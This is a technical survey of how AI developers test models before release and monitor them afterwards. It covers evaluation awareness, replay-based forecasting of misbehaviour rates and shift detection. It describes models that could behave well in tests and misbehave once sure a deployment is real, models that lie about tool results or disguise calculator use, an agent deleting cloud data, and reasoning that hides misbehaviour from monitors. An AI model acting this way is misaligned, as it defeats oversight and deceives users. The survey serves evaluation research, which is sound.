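1. Before releasing a model that they do not yet trust, developers want evidence that it will not cause serious harm.
2. The test has to be safe, so it must prevent the model from doing real damage. For example, a payment system in the test cannot move real money.
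3. A useful deployment gives the model some power to affect the world, and therefore some power to do harm.
4. Test and deployment therefore differ in at least this respect, however realistic the test is.
5. A capable model could look for signs of that difference, for instance by checking whether a payment has appeared in an outside record.
6. A model with harmful aims could behave well until it found such signs, so good behaviour in the test would not show that it was safe.

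Measuring awareness poses the same difficulty, because developers would have to deploy an untrusted model to find out directly whether it can recognize a real deployment.

Steps 1 to 4 are hard to dispute for agents with real powers. Step 5 depends on the model's ability and on what it can check. In a single chat reply, the model may have nothing to check, because any harm comes later, from what the user does with the answer. An agent that works for hours with outside systems has many more chances to check. Step 6 also requires a model that has harmful aims and pursues them consistently over time. None of the experiments on cheating or warnings shows such a model.

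*Deployment Awareness Matters More Than Evaluation Awareness* points out that the model could pass tests without recognizing them if it behaved well by default and misbehaved only when it was confident that its actions were real. The GPT-5.2 detector labelled about 95% of real conversations as real use, but at most about 1% of transcripts from any group of traditional tests. A model that used the same judgment to decide when to misbehave would almost never misbehave in those tests.

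### Replies and what they leave open

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* surveys three ways to reduce the problem: making tests more like deployment, limiting what models learn about evaluations in training, and suppressing models' awareness of being tested.

#### More realistic tests

Anthropic rewrote implausible scenarios in Petri, its tool for automated alignment tests, and added a classifier that checks for realism. Across ten models, both changes reduced the rate at which language model judges found signs of test awareness in the transcripts. The judges could not rule out awareness that did not show in the transcripts.

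OpenAI reports that more capable models are better at detecting inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour, so a test scenario that was realistic enough for one generation of models may not be for the next. According to OpenAI's November 2026 system card, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

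#### Replayed traffic

Testing a model on replayed real conversations removes most clues from the prompt, because real users wrote it. In the GPT-5.2 measurements, all three signs of test awareness appeared at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic. For chat, replaying conversations is the best available solution to the problem of artificial prompts.

Replaying old conversations is a less effective way to disguise a test when the model is an agent. When a replayed model calls a tool, another program usually has to invent the response, because letting an untested model act on live systems would create the danger the test is meant to avoid. OpenAI acknowledges that inconsistencies in these responses can reveal that the environment is artificial. Old conversations also cannot reproduce powers that only the new model will have, and those powers may be the best evidence that a deployment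 is real.

#### Suppressing awareness

Researchers can try to change how the model perceives the test instead of improving the test itself. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* uses a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations. The researchers first trained a model to include type hints, optional notes in Python code, during evaluation but not in deployment. Adding the vector made the model act during a test as it would in deployment.

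They could check this because they had built the difference into the model. For an ordinary model, nobody knows the right answer in advance. If misbehaviour rises under steering, as it did with Claude Opus 4.6, the new rate may be closer to the rate in real use, but it could still be too low if some awareness remains, or too high if steering affects other things. Suppression also treats awareness as a single quantity, but a model that suspects an ability test may behave very differently from one that suspects a safety test.

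Filtering training data to prevent evaluation awareness has worked poorly so far. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher on the anti-scheming project says the team removed examples that mentioned evaluation from an early stage of training, but awareness still rose during a short training run. The researcher expects anyone who trains modern models with reinforcement learning to see the same rise.

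#### Using people to set a limit

*Bounding eval awareness* proposes a way to check whether a model could tell an evaluation from deployment. A trusted team of human experts, helped by language models, would work in two environments and try to tell which was which. One would be built like an evaluation, and the other would have the real powers of a deployment, such as access to the internet and a computing cluster. The team would also train a classifier on the records of its work, since a language model can pick up patterns in text that people miss. If neither the people nor the classifier could tell the environments apart, a model of about the same ability probably could not either.

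This avoids giving an untrusted model real power, but it is expensive. The human team would also get the classifier's help only after its exploration was over, whereas a language model might notice a subtle pattern early and use it to decide where to look next. The proposal covers only models up to roughly the level of human experts, and it predicts that sufficiently superhuman systems will recognize evaluations.

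One commenter points out that even a weaker model, if disposed to do harm, could wait for a situation that no tester could have faked. If one real task in a million were of this kind, a billion tasks would include about 1,000 of them, but a team that examined 500 random tasks would have only a 0.05% chance of seeing one.

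## Predicting misbehaviour by replaying real conversations

When a model continues a real conversation, it shows signs of suspecting a test about as rarely as it does in ordinary use. That makes the replay realistic, but a developer also needs to know whether it predicts failure rates accurately. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI call the method deployment simulation. They used it to forecast how often the company's models would misbehave and compared the forecasts with the rates after release.

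Replaying real conversations makes re-weighting unnecessary, because a random sample of traffic contains each kind of request in about the right proportion. Predictions from replay are still reliable only if conversations after release resemble the sampled ones and the model behaves in the replay as it would in the real product.

### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. Developers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
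2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. The developers add any new kinds to their list and fix the instructions for a grader, another language model that labels each reply. The share of replies with each label is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader labels replies from real traffic, and the developers compare the two sets of rates.

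An opening can include many earlier turns, but the new model writes only one reply. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in early experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in the estimates.

They tested the method on the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from two weeks of GPT-5.4 traffic, and about 200,000 from each of the other models. The grader, a version of GPT-5, checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material. Most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task the model had not done.

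The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One assumes that each kind of misbehaviour will be as common as it was with the previous model. The other uses the "challenging prompts" in OpenAI's system cards, which are real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic. The researchers therefore fitted a line for each category that related earlier models' scores to their real rates. Each line was fitted to only three models, so this method is a weak baseline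 for predicting exact rates. For non-violent wrongdoing, for example, GPT-5.4 had no failures on the challenging prompts, and the line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000 replies, while the real rate was 11.4.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
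|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay's biggest advantage over reusing GPT-5.2's rate was for lying about tools, where the model misstates what a tool returned or invents a result. This behaviour became three times as common, and the replay predicted the new rate to within 5%.

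#### Predicting the direction of a change

A developer deciding whether to release a model may mainly want to know what will get worse. The next table separates large changes in the real rate from small ones. It covers disallowed content across all three model changes, because the challenging prompts cover only nine of those categories.

| Direction predicted correctly | Rate changed by at least 1.5 times | Smaller changes |
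|---|---|---|
| Deployment simulation | 12 of 13 (92%) | 8 of 14 |
| Challenging prompts | 7 of 13 (54%) | 9 of 14 |

For small changes, both methods did little better than chance. The replay got only one large change wrong, predicting less sexual content from GPT-5.2 when the real rate rose by two-thirds. Its lead over the challenging prompts comes from five cases. Three of them concern extremism, where every model had a perfect score on the challenging prompts, so that test could not predict a change in either direction. Without extremism, the replay got 9 of 10 right and the challenging prompts got 7, but the sample is too small to say how much better the replay is. Across all 20 categories, the replay predicted the right direction for 84% of large changes.

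#### Predicting the rate

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports 60 forecasts for three models. The predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

The high correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. Based on the published figures, the correlation with GPT-5.4's observed rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

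The registered comparison found no overall gain over the old rates either. The replay was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The score is based on how surprising the real counts would be if the forecast were true. When all the rates are small, the difference between the two methods in one category is approximately

r × ln(b / f) − (b − f),

where r is the real rate, f is the forecast and b is the previous model's rate. A positive result favours the previous rate. For calculator hacking, in cases per 100,000, this is 35.2 × ln(11.0/1.7) − 9.3, or about 56.

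Common kinds of misbehaviour dominate this score, because the same proportional error carries a larger penalty when r is large. Fabricated facts contributed about +100, calculator hacking +57 and lying about tools −97, while the other 17 categories nearly cancelled out. Because the result depends so much on three categories, the test could easily have missed a real advantage. The replay may still be better than the old rates, even though the test did not show it.

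Williams and colleagues point out that the replay did better when rates changed a lot. Its estimate was closer to the actual rate than the old rate was in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 that changed less. But splitting the categories this way favours the replay in the first group, where the old rate is by definition wrong by at least that factor, and the old rate in the second. Developers also do not know before release which categories will change. The fairer figure is therefore the one for all categories, 11 of 20, although a method that predicts some large changes can still be useful even if it is no more accurate on average.

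The researchers made two corrections that affected these comparisons. After seeing the outcomes, they found they had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the old rate look like a much worse forecast than it was. They also fixed a mistake that had made the challenging-prompts forecasts look too weak. The replay still beat the challenging prompts on exact rates (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation because they made the correction after seeing the results. The original forecasts from March 6, the only ones made before release, did not significantly beat either method.

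### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for information. It first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misalignment known to the researchers in this ChatGPT traffic. When they replayed GPT-5 conversations with GPT-5.1, their automated audit found it, so OpenAI could have used the method to detect the behaviour before release. But the researchers already knew about the behaviour when they ran the audit, and it was fairly common, so the result is weak evidence that the audit would find a rarer or subtler problem.

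The replay was much worse at predicting how common calculator hacking would be in GPT-5.4. It forecast a fall from 11.0 to 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. A developer who relied on the forecast would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. With about 700,000 conversations, the researchers could rule out new kinds that occur more than about once in 35,000 replies, assuming the audit finds anything that occurs at least ten times in the sample. Their only evidence for that assumption is one retrospective success with calculator hacking.

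### Changed conversations or an unfaithful replay?

A forecast can be wrong because users' conversations have changed, or because the replay differs from the real product. To separate these, Williams and colleagues ran a second replay after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered openings from its own traffic. This gives three rates for each kind of misbehaviour:

- A: GPT-5.4 replays GPT-5.2's conversations (the forecast)
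- B: GPT-5.4 replays its own conversations
- C: GPT-5.4 in real use

The model and the test environment are the same in A and B, so any difference comes from the conversations. B and C have the same mix of conversations, so any difference comes from the environment. The total error is the product of the two:

A / C = (A / B) × (B / C)

Suppose A is 20, B is 10 and C is 30. The unfaithful environment cuts the estimate to a third, from 30 to 10, and the older conversations then double it to 20. The forecast is too low by a factor of only 1.5 because the two errors partly cancel, so a forecast can be fairly accurate even when each error is larger.

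For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment must have contributed at least a factor of eight.

Calculator hacking depends on a tool, and tool use is where a replay is most likely to differ from the real product. A browser returns different pages from one week to the next, and a file that the user mentioned may no longer exist. But Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was the software they used to generate the replies, which differed from the kind that serves ChatGPT users. They have since fixed this.

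This is encouraging for OpenAI, because a company can improve its own software more easily than it can predict what users will do. But the result comes from two similar chat models released a few months apart. A model with major new abilities could attract new users and new kinds of task, so the conversations might cause more of the error. Williams and colleagues say their results should not be read as evidence that the method would still work after such a change.

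#### Variation within one release

The rate of misbehaviour also changes while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates within the GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 releases. For the median category, the rate varied more within a release than between releases, but the reverse was true for the categories with the most variation.

Some of this variation is chance. GPT-5.1's sample of about 200,000 conversations covers four weeks, so a behaviour that occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies would appear about five times a week. Chance alone could easily produce three cases one week and seven the next. The rest of the variation could come from changes in users' behaviour or from OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions and other settings during these periods.

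The variation affects which conversations are best to replay. A long period covers more situations and evens out seasonal effects such as school holidays, while a short recent one is closer to the traffic the new model will receive. The researchers used long periods but now think recent traffic might have been better. The variation also limits how accurate any single forecast can be. If a rate moves between 10 and 20 during a release, even a perfect forecast of the average will be wrong in most weeks.

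### Simulating an agent's tools

Tools are an even bigger problem for agents. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and many of them read or change files and outside services.

Since an unreleased model cannot safely act on real systems, Williams and colleagues used a second language model to invent the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding tool. The simulator could draw on four things:

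- the original conversation, including any tool errors that had occurred
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of earlier tool calls and the responses to them
- read-only access to network services

Reproducing errors is important because unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave. A commenter on the forum version of the study by Williams and colleagues adds that these failures also make models suspect they are being tested, both in real use and in replays.

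To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all four. Random guessing would give 50%. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to those in real use, although OpenAI describes them as "just about" within the margin of error.

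The 49.5% figure depends on the judge. The researchers improved the simulator and the judge's instructions against each other over eight rounds, but a more capable judge might still notice more. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, and the simulated version passed as real 42% of the time. The model under test had also changed, so the lower figure may not be due to the judge alone.

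Making a test more realistic also does not necessarily change the failure rate. In research from its fellowship programme, Anthropic gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Its tests for cheating then passed as real 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%, but the rate of cheating did not change significantly. A more direct check is to compare the replay's failure rates with those in real use, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4.

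### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts, but the fifth step has proved difficult. Its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 gave forecasts and warned of "significant biases" in some of them. By the time of GPT-5.6, OpenAI had changed the replay so much that it could not fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with the real rates. Improving a method between releases is reasonable, but OpenAI could have kept its earlier forecasts testable by running the old version once more alongside the new one.

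In one partial success, replaying internal coding tasks suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5. These are actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' real use of the model.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers OpenAI's next major model, reports a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misalignment, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. The difference is probably too large to be due to chance, but two other factors might explain part of it.

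Test awareness is one possible explanation for the improvement. Astra's written reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol when tasks in which either model showed such signs were excluded, so stated awareness does not account for the improvement, though unstated awareness could.

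The second is that the monitor detects misalignment largely by reading a model's reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour. If the monitor caught 80% of serious cases for Sol and 60% for Astra, Astra would receive 25% fewer flags even if both models misbehaved equally often. The detection rates would have to differ much more than that to explain the whole fall from 73 to 34, but the true improvement may be smaller than 53%.

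### WildChat as a public substitute

Only OpenAI can replay its private conversations. To test whether outsiders could use the method, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies to 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset, and compared the results with the models' real rates of misbehaviour.

Estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private traffic. If the real rate is 20 per 100,000, an estimate off by a factor of 1.75 would be about 11 or 35, and one off by a factor of 2.44 would be about 8 or 49. Estimates from WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Estimates this accurate are useful for getting a rough idea of which failures are common, but not for choosing between two similar models.

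Outsiders usually cannot read a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for the misalignment categories from 2.5 to 3.1, which was not statistically significant. But the effect varies by category. The companion post *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, probably because a grader needs to know how sure the model was to tell that it hid its doubts.

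Sheahan and Carroll also included OpenAI's o3 and the original GPT-5, so their figures differ slightly. Across five models and 19 categories, the correlation between WildChat rates and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. When WildChat conversations were replayed, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use, although the conversations are two years older than the behaviour. Replays can therefore reveal a new model's behaviour even if nothing like it occurred in the original conversations.

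#### Much larger errors for agent-related behaviour

Predictions from WildChat were less accurate for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools and promising to work in the background. They report that errors were about 37 times as large for these categories as for the others.

The figure of 37 is hard to reconcile with the post's other results. An error factor cannot be less than 1, so if it was 37 times as large in the six agent-related categories, it must have averaged at least 37 there. But the post gives an average error of 3.6 for all eight misalignment categories, which include those six. The two figures must use different kinds of average. A few enormous errors could produce both, since they raise an ordinary average far more than a geometric one. A second measure, which allows for chance in small counts, also showed significantly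 larger errors for the agent-related categories. The weakness is therefore real, but a typical error in these categories is probably much less than 37 times as large.

The likely reason is that WildChat contains almost no agent tasks. About 67% of the sampled conversations have at most two user turns, and 3% consist only of a greeting. The real rates in this comparison came from ChatGPT, where agent tasks are less common than in Codex, so WildChat may be an even worse guide to coding agents. Sheahan and Carroll call for public collections of agent tasks that developers have checked against their private traffic.

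### A ranking that matched Petri's

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare models from different companies. They had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 prompts, and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each answer contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated testing tool. For those eleven, the WildChat and Petri rankings had a correlation of 0.973 and agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models.

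This is surprising because the two methods use such different conversations. Petri creates artificial scenarios that tempt a model into serious misbehaviour, such as deceiving its overseers or protecting itself from shutdown. WildChat consists mostly of short, ordinary requests.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for why the WildChat and Petri rankings match. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also holds in high-stakes situations. If so, a test on public data could provide evidence about dangers that it doesn't directly measure. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as inventing facts or agreeing too readily to requests. Both tests would then be measuring general quality, and the match would provide little evidence about rare, serious misbehaviour. The researchers don't know which explanation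 is right, but comparing WildChat's ranking with Petri's results on only the most serious scenarios would help to find out.

A third possibility is that both rankings largely follow the models' release dates. Newer models do better on both tests, so the rankings would tend to agree even if the tests measured different things. Comparing models of about the same age would show how much agreement remains without this effect. Sheahan and Carroll also had to infer the names of some models in the Petri results from release dates, so they may have misidentified some.

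The judge may have favoured OpenAI's models, because OpenAI trains its models on similar ideas of what is acceptable. Using o3 as the judge gave almost the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.971. But o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the bias, so a judge from another company would be a better check.

### Traffic and failures that the replay misses

The main study covers only part of how people use OpenAI's models. Its ChatGPT samples came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and everything sent through Codex or through the API, which other companies use to build products. A company that processes insurance claims with a model through the API, for instance, cannot assume the ChatGPT rates apply to its use of the model.

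All the rates also depend on OpenAI's own graders. Using the same grader before and after release keeps the comparison consistent, but the rates can still be wrong. If the grader misses half of all cases both times, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly while the true rate is twice as high. False alarms also matter because the behaviours are rare. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 produces 10 false cases per 100,000, about as many as the total reported for several categories. OpenAI had validated the graders for its system cards, but outsiders cannot check the labels on private conversations.

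A replay of one reply can also miss harm that builds up over a long task, where each action may look acceptable even though the sequence leads to an outcome the user would not want. OpenAI paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks after several incidents, and concluded that tests should match the length of the work models do in practice.

The method also cannot measure very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations likely to cause trouble and then correcting for the oversampling. This would not help with a failure that depends on an ability the old model lacked, because old conversations would not require that ability. Past traffic also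 doesn't contain the attacks that people will design for the new model once they can try it, so developers still need experts to attack the model before release.

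## Detecting harmful shift after release

No test or forecast made before release is certain to hold, so developers also need to notice when a system gets worse in use. They can see its inputs immediately, but the right answers often arrive late, cost money to get, or never arrive. A bank finds out months later whether a borrower defaulted, and a company that wants to know whether a chatbot's answer was harmful may have to pay someone to read it.

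Many teams monitor a deployed model's inputs for changes. But on a large service, a two-sample test finds a difference between almost any two months of traffic, and many of these differences are harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a monitoring system should raise an alarm only when the error rate has risen by more than some tolerance. They trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and tested it on blurred digits, digits with a zigzag line across them, and digits that had been moved within the image. Only moving the digits consistently raised the error rate by more than their tolerance, though it is arguably the least serious of the three changes to a human eye.

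### A judge for all traffic and people for a sample

An automatic judge, such as a language model, can score every case, but its mistakes bias the result. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, correct this bias with a small sample that people check:

estimated rate = judge's rate on all traffic + (people's rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

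Suppose the judge flags 1.2% of all traffic. In the sample that people also checked, the judge flags 1.3% and people find 1.8%. The judge's rate is 0.5 points too low in that sample, so the estimate for all traffic is 1.2% + 0.5 points = 1.7%.

The people's figure of 1.8% is also an unbiased estimate, so the judge helps only by making the estimate more precise. With a sample of 1,000 cases, the people's figure has a standard error of 0.42 percentage points. If 12 of the judge's 13 flags in the sample are correct, the combined estimate has a standard error of 0.26 points, which people alone would have to check about 2,500 cases to match. But if only 5 of the 13 flags are correct, the standard error is 0.46 points, and the developer would do better to ignore the judge. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply both of the judge's rates by a weight, which they keep adjusting according to how well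 the judge has recently matched people's answers.

The correction works only if the sample people check is random and current. If they check only the cases that users complain about, the difference between their rate and the judge's is a poor estimate of the judge's bias on the rest of the traffic. Answers that arrive a month late can correct only for the bias the judge had a month ago. The method therefore helps when answers are expensive, but much less when they arrive late, as with loan defaults.

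### Why repeated checks need special bounds

The alarm sounds when a lower bound on the error rate in use exceeds an upper bound on the rate before release plus the tolerance. Suppose the upper bound is 1.0% and the tolerance is 0.5 percentage points, so the limit is 1.5%. The estimated rate in use of 1.7% doesn't trigger the alarm, because its ordinary 95% lower bound is about 1.3%, which is below the limit.

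Ordinary bounds are valid for a single check. A developer who tests a fresh batch every week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 93% chance of at least one within a year, even if nothing changes. Adding each week's data to the old makes the checks less independent, but the chance of a false alarm still grows with repeated checks. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, an ordinary bound recalculated as data came in soon exceeded its nominal error rate of 10%.

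One solution is to divide the 5% allowance for false alarms among the checks, for example 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and so on. By the tenth check only 0.005% is left, so raising an alarm takes very strong evidence. This is stricter than necessary because successive checks share most of their data. A confidence sequence accounts for this overlap. It is a series of bounds that are all correct at once with, say, 95% probability, so the developer can check as often as they like and stop at any point.

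These bounds usually apply to the average error rate since monitoring began, which can hide a recent change. Suppose a model has an error rate of 1% for a year and then jumps to 3%. With a tolerance of 0.5 points, the average takes more than 17 weeks to cross the limit, even with perfect measurement. To address this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any test detects a harmful shift. This weakens the guarantee, because if each test is allowed a 1% chance of a false alarm, false alarms will eventually happen, though the average wait for one is at least 100 steps.

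How quickly a monitor detects harm also depends on the size of the harm. For a related method, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay is inversely related to the rise in the error rate. Small rises therefore take longer to detect, and they may also be hard to distinguish from ordinary weekly swings in misbehaviour within one deployment.

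### An alarm for a language model

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, as it answered questions from several benchmarks. At each step the monitor received 16 questions, only one of which came with its correct answer. For the other 15, it used a second model's answers instead. From step 200 the researchers added harder questions.

The average error rate crossed the limit at step 280. A monitor that used only the correct answers raised the alarm at about step 530. Adding the second model moved the alarm to about step 500, which required about 30 fewer checked answers and shortened the delay after the crossing by 12%. With GPT-4.1, the strongest judge tested, the alarm came at about step 450, almost a third less delay than with the correct answers alone.

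The harder questions were ones that another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had answered wrongly. Some of the judges were probably less accurate on them too, so they may have become less reliable just when the monitor depended on them. This makes the experiment a fair test of the correction, but it may understate how much a judge helps under other shifts.

By default, the researchers allowed up to a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and many companies would want a lower limit. In their simplified formula, the delay is proportional to ln(1/δ), where δ is the part of that chance allotted to deployment data. Reducing δ from 20% to 5% would make the delay about 1.9 times as long.

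### Monitoring by disagreement

If nobody can supply current answers, a developer can look for cases that the training data did not settle. Several models may do equally well on familiar data and still disagree about unfamiliar inputs, where at most one of the conflicting answers can be right. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, turn this into a method called D3M:

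1. Train a classifier whose last layer gives a range of plausible outputs for each input instead of a single one.
2. Draw many sets of predictions from that range for a batch of familiar data. Record the largest share of cases on which any set disagrees with the classifier's main predictions.
3. Repeat this for many familiar batches to find out how much disagreement is normal.
4. Do the same for each new batch in use, and raise an alarm if its disagreement is higher than in, say, 90% of the familiar batches.

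The monitor does not need the training data after release, which is useful for a hospital that can't keep patients' records for this purpose. But the developer has to build the special last layer into the classifier, so a customer can't add it to a closed model.

The table shows how often D3M detected three shifts known to lower accuracy. Recht and colleagues made the rebuilt images as a new version of the CIFAR-10 test set.

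| Shift | Batches of 10 cases | Batches of 50 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, new hospitals | 38% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10, rebuilt images | 40% | 74% |
| Tumour images, new hospitals | 89% | 99% |

The results for heart disease varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points for batches of 50. On hospital records, a model that predicts deaths barely got worse over several years, and D3M raised few alarms. D3M raised alarms when the researchers trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and applied it to other age groups, where its performance clearly fell.

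The false-alarm rate applies to each batch, so a hospital that tested one batch a week at the 10% level would get about five false alarms a year even with no shift.

#### What the guarantee covers

Nguyen and colleagues prove their guarantees for an idealized version of D3M, applied to classifiers with two possible answers. With enough data, this version rarely raises an alarm if disagreement has not increased, and usually raises one if the largest possible disagreement is higher on the new data than on the old. If a harmful shift does not increase that maximum, the method may raise an alarm hardly more often than it would by chance, however much data it has. This can happen when the original classifier is poor, because plausible alternatives then disagree with it a lot even on familiar data.

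The guarantee is about disagreement, which is only weakly linked to error. The proof that more disagreement implies more errors requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε). Here ε is a small allowance for error, and κ is a ceiling on the total variation distance, the largest difference between the old and new distributions in the probability of any event. But disagreement between two models is itself an event, so its probability can't rise by more than κ, and no real shift meets the condition. An alarm from D3M therefore shows that the training data leave the answers uncertain, but the classifier may still be right.

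### Which fault caused the loss?

Engineers can't tell from an alarm alone what to repair. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If its data suddenly show less listening, users may have lost interest, which makes them more likely to leave. Or the software may have failed to match users with their listening records and filled in zeros, in which case they are no more likely to leave than before.

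Common methods for estimating the effect on accuracy each assume one of the two causes. Importance weighting gives more weight to old users who listened little. Optimal transport changes the old users' listening figures and keeps their outcomes the same. The table shows the average error of each estimate, in F1 points out of 100.

| What changed | Assume no effect | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
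|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 12 | 1 | 41 |
| Software lost the records | 9 | 16 | 5 |
| Both | 6 | 11 | 36 |

Each method works well for the cause it assumes. When both things happened, assuming no effect was more accurate than either.

Leest and colleagues' method handles the two causes, software faults and changes in users, separately. Engineers use log data, such as the share of failed matches, to find which software steps have changed. They reproduce those faults in old data with known outcomes, then re-weight the data to match current users on features that the faults did not affect. The model's score on this adjusted data estimates its current performance. Repeating the test without one of the faults estimates how much fixing that fault would help.

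With missing-data faults in 12 public prediction tasks, this method's estimates of F1 were off by an average of 2.6 points, compared with 4.0 for importance weighting and 4.8 for assuming no effect. In loan-default prediction with similar faults, however, assuming no effect gave slightly better estimates of F1.

In a 12-week example based on the music service, the tests also changed which repair looked most urgent. In week 6, many users' profiles failed to load, but fixing this would have helped little. A problem with payment types looked smaller but mattered most. In week 12, updating the stale listening data would have lowered F1.

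The researchers inserted all the faults themselves, and the method took as input which ones were present. Estimates were worse when some faults went unidentified, and the researchers did not test what happens when engineers identify the wrong fault. The method would miss a real fault that leaves no trace in the logs.

### When the right answers change

Concept shift is the hardest case for monitoring. Suppose a new law raises an assistant's error rate on tax questions from 10% to 40%, while users keep asking the same questions in the same words.

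D3M detects nothing, because the plausible models learned the old law and agree as much as before. Nguyen and colleagues' guarantee does not cover this case because it assumes that the right answers stay the same. Counterfactual testing replays last year's questions with last year's answers and still estimates 10%. An automatic judge that also learned the old law flags 10% too. But in the checked sample, people who know the new law find 40%, so prediction-powered monitoring estimates 10% + (40% − 10%) = 40%. If the checkers don't know about the new law, this method fails too.

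The music example may contain such a case. In week 8, the share of users who left almost doubled from the week before, and the model's performance fell sharply even without the inserted faults. Counterfactual testing did not detect the fall. The cause is unknown and could instead be a change in the users that the unaffected features did not capture. Outcomes took 37 days to arrive, so the service would not have seen week 8's outcomes until week 13.

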